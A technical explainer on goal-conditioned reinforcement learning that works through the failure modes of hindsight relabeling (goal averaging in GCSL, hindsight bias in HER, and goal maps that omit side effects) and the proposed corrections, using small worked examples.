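Two of the researchers behind GCSL, Benjamin Eysenbach and Sergey Levine, were also among those who found its main weakness. Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022), in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, studied the whole family of methods that relabel attempts with their outcomes and clone the actions. They proved that a round of this training amounts to two operations. Write β(a | s, g) for the policy that collected the data under goal g. The first operation averages over goals:

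β(a | s) = Σ_g β(a | s, g) · p(g | s)

where p(g | s) is how often g was the commanded goal when the agent was in state s. The result describes what the agent does in s if nobody knows what it was trying to reach. The second operation reweights this average for each goal:

π(a | s, g) ∝ Q(s, a, g) · β(a | s)

Here Q(s, a, g) measures how often the agent reached g after taking a in s. By Bayes' rule, an action is common among attempts that reached g if the agent took it often and it often led to g.

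Eysenbach and colleagues prove that, after reweighting, the new policy for g reaches g at least as well as the policy averaged over goals. But the agent started with a policy specific to g, which may have been much better than the average, and the averaging step discards it.

Their example has one state, two equally common goals, and an action that is a single number. The starting policies for the two goals favour different actions. One round of cloning lowers the policies' reward by about 13 percent. They use cases like this to show that cloning relabeled data can fail to find the best policy, can make a policy worse, and, when repeated, can make the policy worse every time.

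The harm from averaging depends on how much the goals overlap. If the agent visits different states for different goals, averaging has no effect, because each state has data from only one goal. If several goals require similar actions, averaging gives the network more data on those actions and can help. Averaging does harm when attempts at different goals pass through the same states but need different actions there. Eysenbach and colleagues expect this more often when starting states vary, when there are many kinds of goal, and when the outcomes of actions are random.

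### An example with two actions

In a smaller problem, each attempt is one choice between two actions. Action A always reaches goal 1, and action M reaches goal 1 or goal 2 with equal chance. The agent starts with the best possible policy, which is A for goal 1 and M for goal 2. This policy's success rates are 1.00 for goal 1 and 0.50 for goal 2.

Suppose the program runs 120 attempts per round and commands each goal 60 times. In the first round, the agent plays A 60 times and M 60 times. All 60 attempts with A end at goal 1, as do 30 of the attempts with M. After relabeling, goal 1 has 90 demonstrations, of which 60 show A and 30 show M. Cloning reproduces these proportions, so for goal 1 the agent now plays A with probability 60/90 = 0.67 and M with probability 0.33. Its success rate on goal 1 becomes

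0.67 × 1 + 0.33 × 0.5 = 0.83

In the second round, the agent plays A in only 40 of the 60 attempts at goal 1. It plays M in the other 20 and in all 60 attempts at goal 2. The table continues the calculation, using only each round's own data for cloning.

| Round | Attempts with A | Attempts with M | A ending at goal 1 | M ending at goal 1 | New probability of A for goal 1 | New success rate on goal 1 |
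|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 40 | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 30 | 90 | 30 | 45 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

After k rounds, the probability of A is 2/(k + 2), so the success rate on goal 1 falls toward 0.50. The success rate on goal 2 stays at 0.50 because only M reaches it.

Every label in this example is correct, since the 30 attempts with M did end at goal 1. But the agent made those attempts while trying for goal 2, and cloning weights each action by how many successes it produced, not how reliably it produced them. An action that reaches a goal half the time can therefore have more successful examples in the data than one that always reaches it, if the agent uses the less reliable action often enough while pursuing other goals.

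GCSL as published differs from this calculation in two ways that slow or hide the decline. First, it trains on data from all rounds, which gives success rates on goal 1 of 0.83, 0.79 and 0.77 for the first three rounds instead of 0.83, 0.75 and 0.70. Second, when collecting data, the agent takes the most probable action instead of sampling. With equal commands, that action is still A after the first round, so the success rate on goal 1 would stay at 1.00. But if the program commands goal 2 more than twice as often as goal 1, the most probable action for goal 1 becomes M. With 30 commands for goal 1 and 90 for goal 2, goal 1 gets 30 demonstrations of A and 45 of M, and its success rate drops to 0.50 after one round.

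### Why a lower bound allowed this

Theorem 3.1 holds in the example, and performance falls anyway. There is one decision per attempt, so T = 1 and the penalty 4T(T − 1)α² is zero. That leaves

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) + C

In the first round's data, half of all attempts show A with the label "goal 1", a quarter show M with the label "goal 1", and a quarter show M with the label "goal 2". So the cloning objective is

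J_GCSL(π) = ½ log π(A | 1) + ¼ log π(M | 1) + ¼ log π(M | 2)

The starting policy never plays M for goal 1, so its middle term is the logarithm of zero and its score is minus infinity. The cloned policy scores ½ log 0.67 + ¼ log 0.33 + ¼ log 1 = −0.48. Training has raised the floor, but over the same round the average success rate across the two goals dropped from 0.75 to 0.67.

| | Starting policy | After one round |
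|---|---|---|
| Cloning score J_GCSL | minus infinity | −0.48 |
| Floor under performance, with C = 0.75 | minus infinity | 0.27 |
| Actual average success | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The inequality is true in both columns. A lower bound can rise a lot while the quantity it bounds falls, as long as the two don't meet. To conclude that performance improves, the bound would have to equal the starting policy's actual performance, and here it is infinitely far below. The conditions that Ghosh and colleagues give for a small gap explain why. A quarter of the attempts missed their commanded goal, and all of those used M, while two thirds of the attempts that reached their goal used A.

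Theorem 3.2 does not apply, because M has a random outcome. In a deterministic world, with the last-step objective, full coverage and a policy that receives the horizon, averaging can't cause this kind of harm, since every action that cloning copies for a goal is certain to have led there on time. Eysenbach and colleagues use an objective that also rewards early arrival, so an action that takes a slow route to the goal is worse than one that takes a fast route, even in a deterministic world. How far the theorem's guarantee extends to almost deterministic worlds, where an action can still reach a goal by luck, is a separate question.

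### Undoing the average

If the designer cares about only one goal, the simplest fix is to command only that goal when collecting data. This removes the averaging across goals, and Eysenbach and colleagues show that repeated cloning then becomes equivalent to an older family of algorithms that is guaranteed to find the best policy if every update is exact.

For several goals, they propose a correction. The program trains two networks on the same data. One is the usual cloned policy π(a | s, g). The other, π_N(a | s), clones the actions without seeing any goal, so it learns the average policy. The corrected policy is

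π̃(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) · π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)

Dividing the cloned policy by the average policy π_N leaves a ratio proportional to Q. Multiplying this ratio by β(a | s, g) reweights the agent's previous policy for the same goal. To act, the agent draws many candidate actions from β(a | s, g) and picks one with probability proportional to the ratio.

In the two-action example, the cloned probabilities for goal 1 are 0.67 for A and 0.33 for M, and the average probabilities are 0.50 for each. The ratios are therefore 1.33 and 0.67, or two to one, which is correct because A is twice as reliable as M. The previous policy for goal 1 played only A, so the corrected policy does too, and the success rate stays at 1.00.

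Longer attempts add another problem, because the Q-values assume that the agent continues with the average policy, but it will actually continue with its policy for g. For their convergence proof, Eysenbach and colleagues therefore relabel an attempt with a new goal only if the policy for that goal would have produced it with almost the same probability, within a factor of 1 ± ε. The final policy's score is then within 2γε/(1 − γ)² of the best policy's score. With γ = 0.98, that bound is 4,900ε, and the best possible score is 1. A useful guarantee would therefore require an ε so small that hardly any attempt would qualify for a new label. The researchers dropped the filter in their main experiments, so the guarantee doesn't cover those results.

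The experiments support the diagnosis. In a small grid world with two goals, where the program commanded one goal nine times as often as the other, cloning learned a near-optimal policy for the common goal but not for the rare one, while the corrected method learned both. Eysenbach and colleagues then compared the two methods on the benchmark from the GCSL paper, using the original tasks and two modified versions.

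| Version of the GCSL tasks | Median gain from the correction |
|---|---|
| Original | 3% |
| Data with mostly poor actions | 149% |
| Narrower range of goals | 62% |

Averaging did almost no harm on the original tasks. Eysenbach and colleagues suggest that such benchmarks may be "accidentally easy" because their actions and goals are spread almost evenly. For the version with poor actions, they took a trained GCSL policy and replaced its preferred action with a random other one 95 percent of the time. Cloning copies frequent actions, so it does badly on such data even with only one goal. This probably explains more of the 149 percent gain than the mixing of goals does. The narrower goals, such as door angles from only half the range, are closer to the problem in the two-action example.

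Eysenbach and colleagues also question whether every attempt should be labeled. They tested an agent that had to learn to go far left or far right on a line of squares. They compared labeling every square as a success for one side with labeling only the outermost squares and discarding the rest. Discarding hurt when there were few attempts, because it left too little to learn from, but helped when there was plenty of data, because the remaining attempts were better examples.

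### Can imitating success make a policy worse?

A proof from 2026 appears to contradict all this. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, studies a more general procedure. *Success conditioning* means collecting attempts with some policy π₀, keeping the successful ones, and imitating their actions. Developers of language models do this when they generate many answers, keep the correct ones and train on them. The resulting policy is

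π₊(a | s) = π₀(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the chance of success after action a, and V(s) is the chance of success from state s, both under π₀. An action with an above-average chance of success becomes more probable, and one with a below-average chance becomes less so. Russo proves that if the learner computes this update exactly, the new policy is at least as likely to succeed as π₀ from every state.

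Russo also measures how much π₊ improves on π₀. The *action-influence* at a state is the variance of Q across the actions that π₀ takes there, divided by the square of V. It is large when the choice of action strongly affects success. Russo proves that three quantities are equal at every state: the action-influence, the relative gain from taking one action from π₊ before returning to π₀, and the chi-squared divergence between π₊ and π₀, a standard measure of how much they differ. The relative gain from following π₊ throughout is at least as large, so the policy's change, by this measure, is no greater than its relative improvement.

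This makes the method safe but sometimes very slow. In Russo's example, two actions succeed with probability 0.495 and 0.505. A policy that plays each half the time succeeds with probability 0.5. One round of success conditioning changes the action probabilities to 0.495 and 0.505, which raises the success rate to 0.50005 and achieves 1 percent of the possible gain. Rare actions also take time to become common. If π₀ succeeds 10 percent of the time and plays a perfect action once in 1,000 attempts, one round raises that action's frequency to only once in 100.

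How can Russo prove that imitating successes never hurts, when Eysenbach and colleagues prove that it can? They compare the new policy with different starting policies. When GCSL relabels attempts with their last state, cloning the demonstrations for goal 1 is success conditioning in Russo's sense, with "ended at goal 1" as the definition of success. The policy π₀ is whatever produced the data. Since the data come from attempts at both goals, π₀ is the average over goals. Eysenbach and colleagues compare the result with the agent's previous policy for goal 1. In the two-action example, the success rates on goal 1 are:

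| Round | Previous policy for goal 1 | Average policy that produced the data | New policy for goal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

Russo proves that the new policy in each round is better than the average policy, but it is worse than the previous policy for goal 1. His formula gives the exact size of the improvement over the average policy. In round 1, Q is 1 for A and 0.5 for M, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The action-influence is (0.25/0.75)² = 0.11, so success rises by 11 percent, from 0.75 to 0.83.

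A designer who trains a robot to follow commands wants to know whether it follows them better than before, so GCSL's new policy should be compared with the previous policy for the same goal. This limits a diagnostic that Russo recommends. Because the size of the policy change equals the immediate gain, a developer can estimate the gain without running new attempts, by comparing π₊ with π₀ on the existing successes. But with data pooled across goals, the estimated gain in the first round of the example would be 11 percent, even though success at the commanded goal fell by 17 percent.

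The guarantee is also harder to apply to longer attempts, because Russo's theorems concern a policy that depends only on the current state. He points out that if several policies produced the data, the state may have to include the whole history. GCSL's data fit this description, since the agent's earlier moves often reveal which goal it was pursuing and therefore what it will do next. A network given only the current state and the goal can't use this information. Any real network also only approximates π₊. For deterministic worlds, Russo proves that if the network's cloning loss exceeds the minimum by Δ, its success rate differs from that of π₊ by at most the square root of Δ/2, so an excess of 0.02 could lower the success rate by up to 10 percentage points.

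### What repeated imitation converges to

Russo left open where success conditioning leads if a learner repeats it. Brun and Sun (2026), in *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization*, give an answer. They study the exact update

π_{k+1}(a | s) = π_k(a | s) · Q_k(s, a) / V_k(s)

for a fixed reward, with finitely many states and actions and under mild conditions. They prove that the performance of π_k rises to that of the best policy that uses only actions the initial policy sometimes takes. They credit a result from 2022 by Štrupl and colleagues with a similar limit under somewhat different assumptions. Their main addition is a bound on the number of rounds.

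For a single decision, the bound depends on how much better the best action is than the second best. In the two-action example, suppose the program commands only goal 1 and the agent starts by playing A and M equally often. Because A succeeds twice as often as M, each round doubles the odds in favour of A, from 1:1 to 2:1, 4:1 and 8:1, and the success rate rises from 0.75 to 0.83, 0.90 and 0.94. Brun and Sun's bound guarantees a gap of at most 0.01 after seven rounds. For Russo's two nearly equal actions, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.001 only after 346 rounds.

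Problems with many steps can take far longer. When later rewards count for less, Brun and Sun prove that about (1/ε)^p rounds are enough to come within ε of the best policy, where p depends on the problem and can be very large. For standard methods that compute values exactly, the number of rounds grows only with log(1/ε). Brun and Sun's bound is for the worst case, and they note that typical problems may need fewer rounds.

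In each round of Brun and Sun's update, the policy for a goal starts from the previous policy for that goal, and the odds of A double. Each round of GCSL instead starts from the average over goals. Reweighting still doubles the odds of A relative to that average, but the attempts at goal 2 have already added more M than the reweighting removes. Convergence for one fixed reward therefore doesn't carry over to GCSL with several goals.

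Training on one goal at a time has a drawback too. If the initial policy never takes an action, success conditioning will never learn to take it. An agent that always plays M for goal 1 would stay at 0.50 forever if the program commanded only that goal. Suppose instead that the program commands both goals and the agent plays the worse action for each, M for goal 1 and A for goal 2, with success rates of 0.50 and 0. Its pooled attempts are half A and half M, just as the perfect agent's were, and cloning ignores which command prompted an action. One round of GCSL therefore produces the same policies from either agent, with success rates of 0.83 and 0.50. Averaging over goals can thus help a great deal early in training, when the agent's policies are poor, and do harm later, when they are good.

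## When the goal was reached by luck

GCSL's strongest guarantee and the proof that HER is unbiased both hold only in deterministic environments. In stochastic environments, relabeling can cause an error called hindsight bias, a term from psychology. Lanka and Wu (2018), in *ARCHER*, trace it to a 1975 study by Fischhoff and describe it as people's tendency to exaggerate how predictable an outcome was once they know it.

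### From one hit in ten to eleven in twenty

Suppose the hockey robot again shoots along the boards, and the goal g is the spot two metres right of the net. The shot reaches g one time in ten and otherwise ends in the corner, where the robot can't get the puck back. The robot takes this shot 100 times. The coach commands g in 10 of these attempts, and 1 of the 10 reaches it. In the other 90, the coach commands other spots, but 9 of the shots end at g.

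If HER adds one relabeled copy of each attempt, ten of the copies get the label g.

| Records with goal g | Hits | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Commanded | 1 | 9 |
| Relabeled | 10 | 0 |
| Total | 11 | 9 |

The records show 11 hits in 20, or 55 percent, when the true rate is 10 percent. They omit the misses of g from the 81 shots that went into the corner while the coach wanted some other spot. With four relabeled copies per attempt, a common setting for HER, the records would show 41 hits in 50, or 82 percent.

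Schramm and colleagues derive the general rule. Write P(s′ | s, a) for the true probability that action a leads from s to s′. Write P(g | s′) for the probability that the program will pick g as the substitute goal once the outcome is s′, and P(g | s, a) for the same probability before the outcome. Among the records relabeled with g, the outcome s′ then appears with probability

P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

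This is Bayes' rule, though the full version also accounts for the commanded goal and the number of steps left. After a hit, the program is certain to pick g. Before the shot, the probability that it would pick g was 0.1, so a hit makes that choice 10 times as likely. Multiplying the shot's 0.1 chance of a hit by 10 gives 1, which means that every record relabeled with g is a hit and the relabeled data describe what happens when the shot succeeds.

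Now suppose the robot can also carry the puck to g, which takes 40 steps and always works. With rewards of −1 and 0 and γ = 0.98, an attempt that never reaches g has a value of −50. If the shot takes one step, the values are:

| Action | True value | Value learned from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot along the boards | −45 | −22.5 |
| Carry the puck | −27.3 | −27.3 |

A robot that picks the action with the higher learned value will shoot, and it will reach g one time in ten when it could have got there every time.

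More practice at g would reduce the error in this case. After another 100 shots with g as the commanded goal, the records would contain 31 hits in 130, and the robot would go back to carrying the puck. But practice doesn't help if the shot is equally likely to end at any of ten spots and the coach names each of them equally often. Every 100 shots add 10 commanded and 10 relabeled records for each spot, so the apparent success rate stays at 55 percent for all ten.

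### An action that always looks good

Blier and Ollivier turned this into a general counterexample. They take any environment with finitely many states and add one action, which moves the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. If there were 1,000 equally likely states, each commanded as the goal equally often, and each attempt had one relabeled copy, the action would reach a given state 0.1 percent of the time. But it would succeed in just over 50 percent of the records with that state as the goal. They prove (Theorem 1) that in every such environment, if HER's updates have settled so that they cancel out on average, the Q-function overestimates the value of the freeze action for every goal and in every state where the agent can still move.

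Theorem 2 is the positive result for deterministic environments, where an action in a given state can have only one outcome. Knowing which goal the agent later reached can't change the probability of that outcome, so the ratio in the formula above is 1. Relabeling then changes how often the program trains on each combination of state, action and goal, but not the correct Bellman target for that combination. Blier and Ollivier prove that the average HER update moves the Q-function toward these targets, and that the updates cancel out at the true Q-function.

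They tested both cases on a continuous version of the bit-flipping problem. The agent's position has several coordinates, each of which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Each action shifts one coordinate, and the environment adds a little random noise. With the freeze action available, HER failed to learn, while Q-learning without relabeling succeeded. With six coordinates and no freeze action, HER succeeded and Q-learning failed, because the agent almost never found a reward without relabeling. In every setting where HER learned, it learned fastest, despite the noise.

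### Correcting the Q-function

Lanka and Wu, who wrote before these theorems existed, attribute the bias to the policy. Under the substitute goal, the policy would probably have chosen another action, so they argue that relabeled attempts overstate how likely the recorded action was. Their remedy, ARCHER, multiplies real and relabeled rewards by different factors so that the relabeled ones are higher. With rewards of −1 for a miss and 0 for a success, a relabeled miss might receive −0.5 while a real one receives −1. They tried factors of 0.5, 1 and 2 on two simulated tasks, in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target or flicks a spinner to point at one. ARCHER learned faster than plain HER, though HER later caught up in some runs. The opposite weighting slowed learning.

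These results are weak evidence about luck. Both tasks run in a physics simulator where chance plays little or no part after an attempt starts, so HER should have almost no hindsight bias to correct. The mismatch that Lanka and Wu describe is also a separate problem from hindsight bias. Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, study it in deterministic environments to exclude hindsight bias. They find that it distorts Bellman targets that sum rewards over several recorded steps. Lanka and Wu used one-step targets, which don't have this problem.

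In the hockey example, ARCHER's effect depends on the reward values the designer chose. Suppose a hit ends the attempt with a reward of 1, a miss ends it with 0, and relabeled rewards count double. The estimate for the shot then rises from 0.55 to 1.05, although the true value is 0.10. With rewards of −1 and 0 and double weight on real penalties, the estimate is −45 for the shot and about −41 for carrying the puck (if the robot carried it only when the coach commanded g). The robot now correctly chooses to carry the puck, but the records still show 11 hits in 20, and the estimate for carrying is wrong.

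Blier and Ollivier's own method avoids the bias by never choosing a goal on the basis of what happened next. It shrinks the tolerance around each goal to zero and scales up the reward to compensate. In that limit, the average effect of the reward can be worked out exactly instead of waiting for the agent to hit a goal. For a lookup table with learning rate η, each step makes two changes:

q(s, a, m(s)) ← q(s, a, m(s)) + η

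q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η · (γ · max over a′ of q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g))

The upper line gives credit for the goal achieved in the current state, m(s), before the action takes effect. The lower line passes value back from the next state, for a goal g that the program draws independently of the attempt. A shot into the corner is therefore as likely to count toward the estimate for g as a shot that hits. Although q is a density rather than an ordinary value, it ranks the actions for a given goal in the same order.

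Drawing goals at random makes learning noisier and slower, because a random goal usually has nothing to do with the current step, so value spreads slowly from the goal to the states that lead there. The network also has to output very large numbers close to a goal and very small ones elsewhere. On the simulated arm, the method learned to move the gripper to a target but failed to push a box, which HER could do.

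Schramm and colleagues keep HER's choice of goals and change how much each record counts. Their method, USHER, mixes relabeled goals with goals drawn independently of the outcome, which make up a share α. Each record gets the weight

W = P(g | s, a) / (α · P(g | s, a) + (1 − α) · P(g | s′))

In the hockey example, the coach chose half of the goals before the shot, so α = 0.5. Each hit gets a weight of 0.1 / (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 0.18, and each miss gets a weight of 0.1 / 0.05 = 2. The 11 hits then count as 2 and the 9 misses as 18, which gives the true hit rate of 10 percent.

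In practice nobody knows these probabilities, so the Q-network has a second output that learns to estimate them. The network also receives the commanded goal separately from the goal used for the reward. Because extreme weights make training unstable, Schramm and colleagues limit them to between 1/(1 + c) and 1 + c, and report the best performance with c at about 0.3. In the hockey example, that limit would lower the estimate from 55 percent to only 42 percent, so this setting gives up part of the correction for steadier learning.

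They compared USHER with HER on several tasks that involve chance. A simulated car trained with HER learned to run a red light, while one trained with USHER waited. The success rates they report for two other robots are:

| Task | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a ball to a target, with a 50% chance of wind | 55% | 75% |
| Driving to a goal when an obstacle may block the short path, in simulation | about 50% | nearly 100% |
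| The same driving task on a physical robot | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

In the driving task, the robot trained with HER kept running into the obstacle. The one trained with USHER hit it once and then drove around it. The physical test is too small to show which method is better, since a difference of two successes could easily be due to chance. On the deterministic arm tasks, USHER did as well as HER.

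USHER needs about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. Its proof also assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The throwing task breaks this assumption because the simulator sets the wind at the start of an attempt and the robot can't observe it. USHER still did better than HER there, but it underestimated its rewards.

### Cloning keeps the gamble

Cloning has no Q-function to inflate, but it still copies an unreliable action if that action has sometimes succeeded. In the two-action example, M reaches goal 1 only half the time, yet after one round of cloning the policy chose M for that goal with probability one third. Ten times as much data in the same proportions would produce the same policy.

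Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, study agents that receive a total reward as their goal instead of a place. One of these is Decision Transformer, which predicts the next action with the kind of neural network used in language models. In their example, an agent chooses among three actions, and the policy that collected the data chose each a third of the time. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. The attempts that earned exactly 1 consist of two thirds sure actions and one third gambles. If the agent clones them, its average reward is

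⅔ × 1 + ⅓ × (−2.5) = −0.17

so an agent commanded to earn 1 loses money.

Paster and colleagues also prove exactly when cloning works. They call a goal *consistently achievable* if the policy reaches it every time. With unlimited data and a perfect learner, a goal that sometimes occurs in the data is consistently achievable by the cloned policy if and only if

P(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}) = P(s_t | s_0, a_0, …, a_{t−1}, goal reached)

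In other words, once the actions are known, learning that the attempt succeeded must give no further information about how the environment responded. HER's requirement that the ratio be 1 is equivalent. A goal that the best policy reaches only 90 percent of the time can't meet this strict standard.

Their remedy, ESPER, sorts attempts into groups. It trains the group labels to help predict the agent's actions but not the environment's responses, so a label can show that the agent took a chance but not whether it succeeded. It then replaces each attempt's reward with the average for its group. In the hockey example, the shots would form one group with an average success of 0.1 and the carrying attempts another with an average of 1, so a command for 1 would produce only carrying.

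On the three-action problem, the best average reward was −0.02 for Decision Transformer and 1.0 for ESPER. On a simplified version of the tile puzzle 2048, Decision Transformer won 57 percent of games and ESPER won 81 percent. Increasing the data from 5 percent to all 5 million steps did not improve Decision Transformer's results, as expected from the theorem. ESPER also did better on Connect Four against an opponent that sometimes left a column open, but the paper gives conflicting figures for Decision Transformer there: 0.8 in a table and at most 0.2 in the text.

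ESPER needs a good model of the environment, and its training is sensitive to the settings. Paster and colleagues tested it only with rewards as goals. It is less clear how to apply it when the goals are places, because averaging the corner and the spot two metres right of the net gives a point where the puck never stops.

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) proves that repeated rounds of GCSL need not converge to the best policy in a wide class of environments with random outcomes. One way to restore convergence is to clone only attempts that reached their commanded goal at the commanded time, but this gives up relabeling and so discards most of the data.

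### Slight noise and real gambles

Few robots are perfectly deterministic, so it matters whether the guarantees still hold with a little noise. In *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues (2025) analyze cloning in environments whose transition probabilities are close to those of a deterministic one. After any fixed number of rounds, the average probability of reaching the commanded goal is continuous at the deterministic environment, so the loss from noise goes to zero as the noise does. The policy is continuous only in a weaker, relative sense. Roughly speaking, when several actions are equally good, a tiny amount of noise can change how often the agent picks each of them without affecting its success.

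For an unlimited number of rounds, they prove similar results in two special cases, one of which is a deterministic environment with a single best policy. They also prove them in general for a version of the method that mixes some random actions into the policy after every round. When the dynamics are far from deterministic, there is no such guarantee, and they give an example in which an arbitrarily small change to the environment makes the success rate jump. All of these results assume finitely many states and unlimited data.

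A designer can't determine from continuity alone how much noise is acceptable, because the effect of noise also depends on how often the robot has used each action. Suppose a push sends a box to the intended square 99 percent of the time and to the next square 1 percent of the time. If the robot has used this push as often as the correct push for the next square, the cloned policy wrongly picks it for that square 1 percent of the time. If the robot has used it fifty times as often, that figure rises to 34 percent.

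HER's tolerance around each goal offers some protection against noise. With the 7 cm tolerance of the 2017 pushing task, an error of a few millimetres would rarely change which goals a push reached. Experiments also suggest that HER can handle some noise. It succeeded on the noisy version of bit-flipping, and Schramm and colleagues found that it drove a simulated car well at low noise but overestimated its values more as the noise increased. Plain HER is therefore a reasonable choice for a robot with slightly imprecise motors, and a correction may add work for little benefit.

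By contrast, an inflated estimate can change what the robot does at a traffic light or on a path that may be blocked, because the risky action is a shortcut, a failure is hard to undo, and the safe alternative is slow. Such gambles can also arise in a world without randomness. The rut always deflects the puck the same way, but if the state doesn't include the rut, the same shot seems to have different results on different days. Missing information, which Paster and colleagues also count as a source of chance, is common in driving and conversation. If a camera can detect the rut, adding the rut to the state may be simpler than reweighting the data, since the robot can then learn when the shot works.

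A designer can test for hindsight bias by comparing the Q-function's value at the start of an attempt with the reward the robot then collects, averaged over many attempts. Schramm and colleagues measured bias this way. Other errors can also inflate a Q-function, so it helps to repeat the test in a simulation with the random events switched off. If the gap between value and reward disappears, the random events probably caused it.

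## What the goal description leaves out

A relabeled attempt can train the wrong behavior even when luck played no part in it, because the goal map determines which differences between attempts affect the reward. The map in the 2017 robot-arm tasks keeps only the object's position, so two attempts that move the box along the same path earn the same rewards, however hard the arm pressed and whatever it knocked over. Andrychowicz and colleagues report that the arm learned a mixture of pushing and rolling the box. Either works for a plain box, but under the same rewards, a robot that rolled a cup of coffee to its target would also earn full reward, even though the coffee would spill.

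### When an omission is harmless

Leaving something out of the goal map is harmless if the designer's judgment of an attempt depends only on what the map records. Write U(τ, g) for how good the designer would consider trajectory τ as an attempt at goal g. The condition is that some function u satisfies

U(τ, g) = u(m(s_0), m(s_1), …, m(s_T), g)

for every trajectory and every goal. In other words, if two attempts achieve the same goals at the same times, the designer must think them equally good. The condition is stricter for a method that labels each attempt only with its final goal, as the simplest form of GCSL does. There, the judgment may depend only on m(s_T) and g.

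A designer can test a map by looking for two attempts that it assigns the same goal but that she would grade differently. The search should cover the place where the robot will work. An arm at an otherwise empty simulated table has nothing to knock over, so its success there is no evidence that the map is good enough for a kitchen.

### One cup, two goal maps

Suppose a robot has to bring a full cup of coffee to a coaster. It can swing the cup over in 2 steps, which always spills the coffee, or carry it carefully in 10 steps, which never does. Of 100 recorded attempts that ended at the coaster, 90 were swings. A position map records only where the cup is, while a fuller map also records whether it is upright or spilled. The table uses HER's rewards of −1 and 0 with γ = 0.98.

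| | Position map | Fuller map |
|---|---|---|
| Command | on the coaster | on the coaster, upright |
| Goal that a swing achieves | on the coaster | on the coaster, spilled |
| Goal that a carry achieves | on the coaster | on the coaster, upright |
| HER's value for the swing, given the command | −1 | −50 |
| HER's value for the carry, given the command | −8.3 | −8.3 |
| GCSL's demonstrations for the command | 90 swings, 10 carries | 10 carries |

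With the position map, HER learns the swing that spills, because it arrives sooner. GCSL copies the mixture in its data, so it spills nine times in ten.

With the fuller map, "on the coaster, spilled" becomes a separate goal, which nobody needs to command. The 90 swings are still correct examples of how to reach it. The robot learns how to spill coffee on a coaster, just as an arm learns to push a box into corners where nobody wants it, but it spills the coffee only when commanded to.

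This protection leaves GCSL with 10 demonstrations for the command instead of 100, and early in training it may have none. The only upright cups in the data may then be ones that the robot barely moved, so it has to learn short moves first and build up to longer ones. The fuller map also has to record the right property of the cup. If it records the angle, a robot that spilled the coffee and then stood the empty cup up again would satisfy "upright", so the amount of coffee in the cup would be a better choice. Neither map would include a vase that the robot broke on the way.

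### Charging for the means

HER offers another remedy, because its reward can be any function of the state, the action and the goal. The designer can keep the position map and subtract a cost c when the coffee spills:

r(s, a, g) = r_position(s, a, g) − c · spill(s, a)

The spill penalty c doesn't depend on the goal, so the program includes it unchanged in every relabeled copy. If the spill happens on the second step, the swing is worth −1 − 0.98c and the carry is still worth −8.3. The robot therefore carries the cup if c is above about 7.5. With c = 5 it still spills, because the swing is worth −5.9. The designer could add a penalty for the vase or for excessive force in the same way, but would have to decide how much each matters compared with a step of delay.

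The penalty only works if the program can compute it from the stored attempt and the networks receive the information they need to avoid it. In the 2017 experiments, the policy received the positions of the gripper, object and target and the distance between the fingers. It did not receive the object's rotation, so it could not have detected a cup starting to tip. A large penalty can also discourage the robot from trying, so a robot that spills every cup it moves might learn not to touch cups. Some distance-based rewards discouraged the robot from trying in those experiments.

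Plain GCSL has no reward, so the designer can't subtract a penalty for spilling, and the policy learns to imitate the 90 swings along with the 10 carries. The designer can include spills in the goal map or delete the attempts with spills before training. Deleting works for clear faults, but not for tradeoffs such as spilling a few drops to deliver much faster.

### Success without acting

A position map also leaves out whether the robot caused the result. If the arm never touches the box, relabeling counts the attempt as a success at leaving the box where it was. *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) compares this to a penalty kick in which the player misses the ball. The ball stays where it started, so the kick did not determine its final position.

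The label is correct, since leaving the box alone is the right action when it is already at the target. But the robot rarely needs to learn this. Andrychowicz and colleagues discarded every starting position that already satisfied the commanded goal. Early in training, relabeling can still fill the buffer with examples of a box already at its target. Because the network shares its weights across goals, training on them may also raise the estimated value of doing nothing when the target is somewhere else.

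Manela and Biess remove these examples with a filter. Before storing a relabeled transition, the program checks whether the substitute goal was already met before the action, and discards the transition if it was. They tested the filter on three simulated tasks in which a hand or a two-jointed arm has to pick up a ball and throw it at a target, with 15 training runs for each version. Plain HER's success rate stayed near zero. The filter raised it on all three tasks, though by less where the ball was easier to reach. Adding a rule that favoured substitute goals similar to the real targets raised it further.

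They also compared the Q-function's estimates at the start of an attempt. Plain HER mostly gave higher estimates than the filtered versions, even though it performed worse. This overestimation can occur without random events, so it is different from the problem of a lucky bounce.

The filter also discards some useful training data. In the three-bit example, step 2 started at 100 and left it. The copy of that step with the substitute goal 100 received a reward of −1, which teaches the agent to stay, and the filter would delete that copy. Nothing is lost if an attempt ends as soon as it reaches its goal, which is how Manela and Biess justify the filter. But in the 2017 pushing task, the box has to be at the target after 50 steps, so the robot needs some examples of letting the box stay there.

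Objects that move by themselves get past this filter. In air hockey, the puck keeps sliding whether or not the robot hits it, so its position keeps changing and most substitute goals look new. Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, therefore ask whether the robot made a difference. They say that object i interacts with object j if removing i would change the probability of what happened to j:

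p(s′_j | s) ≠ p(s′_j | s without i)

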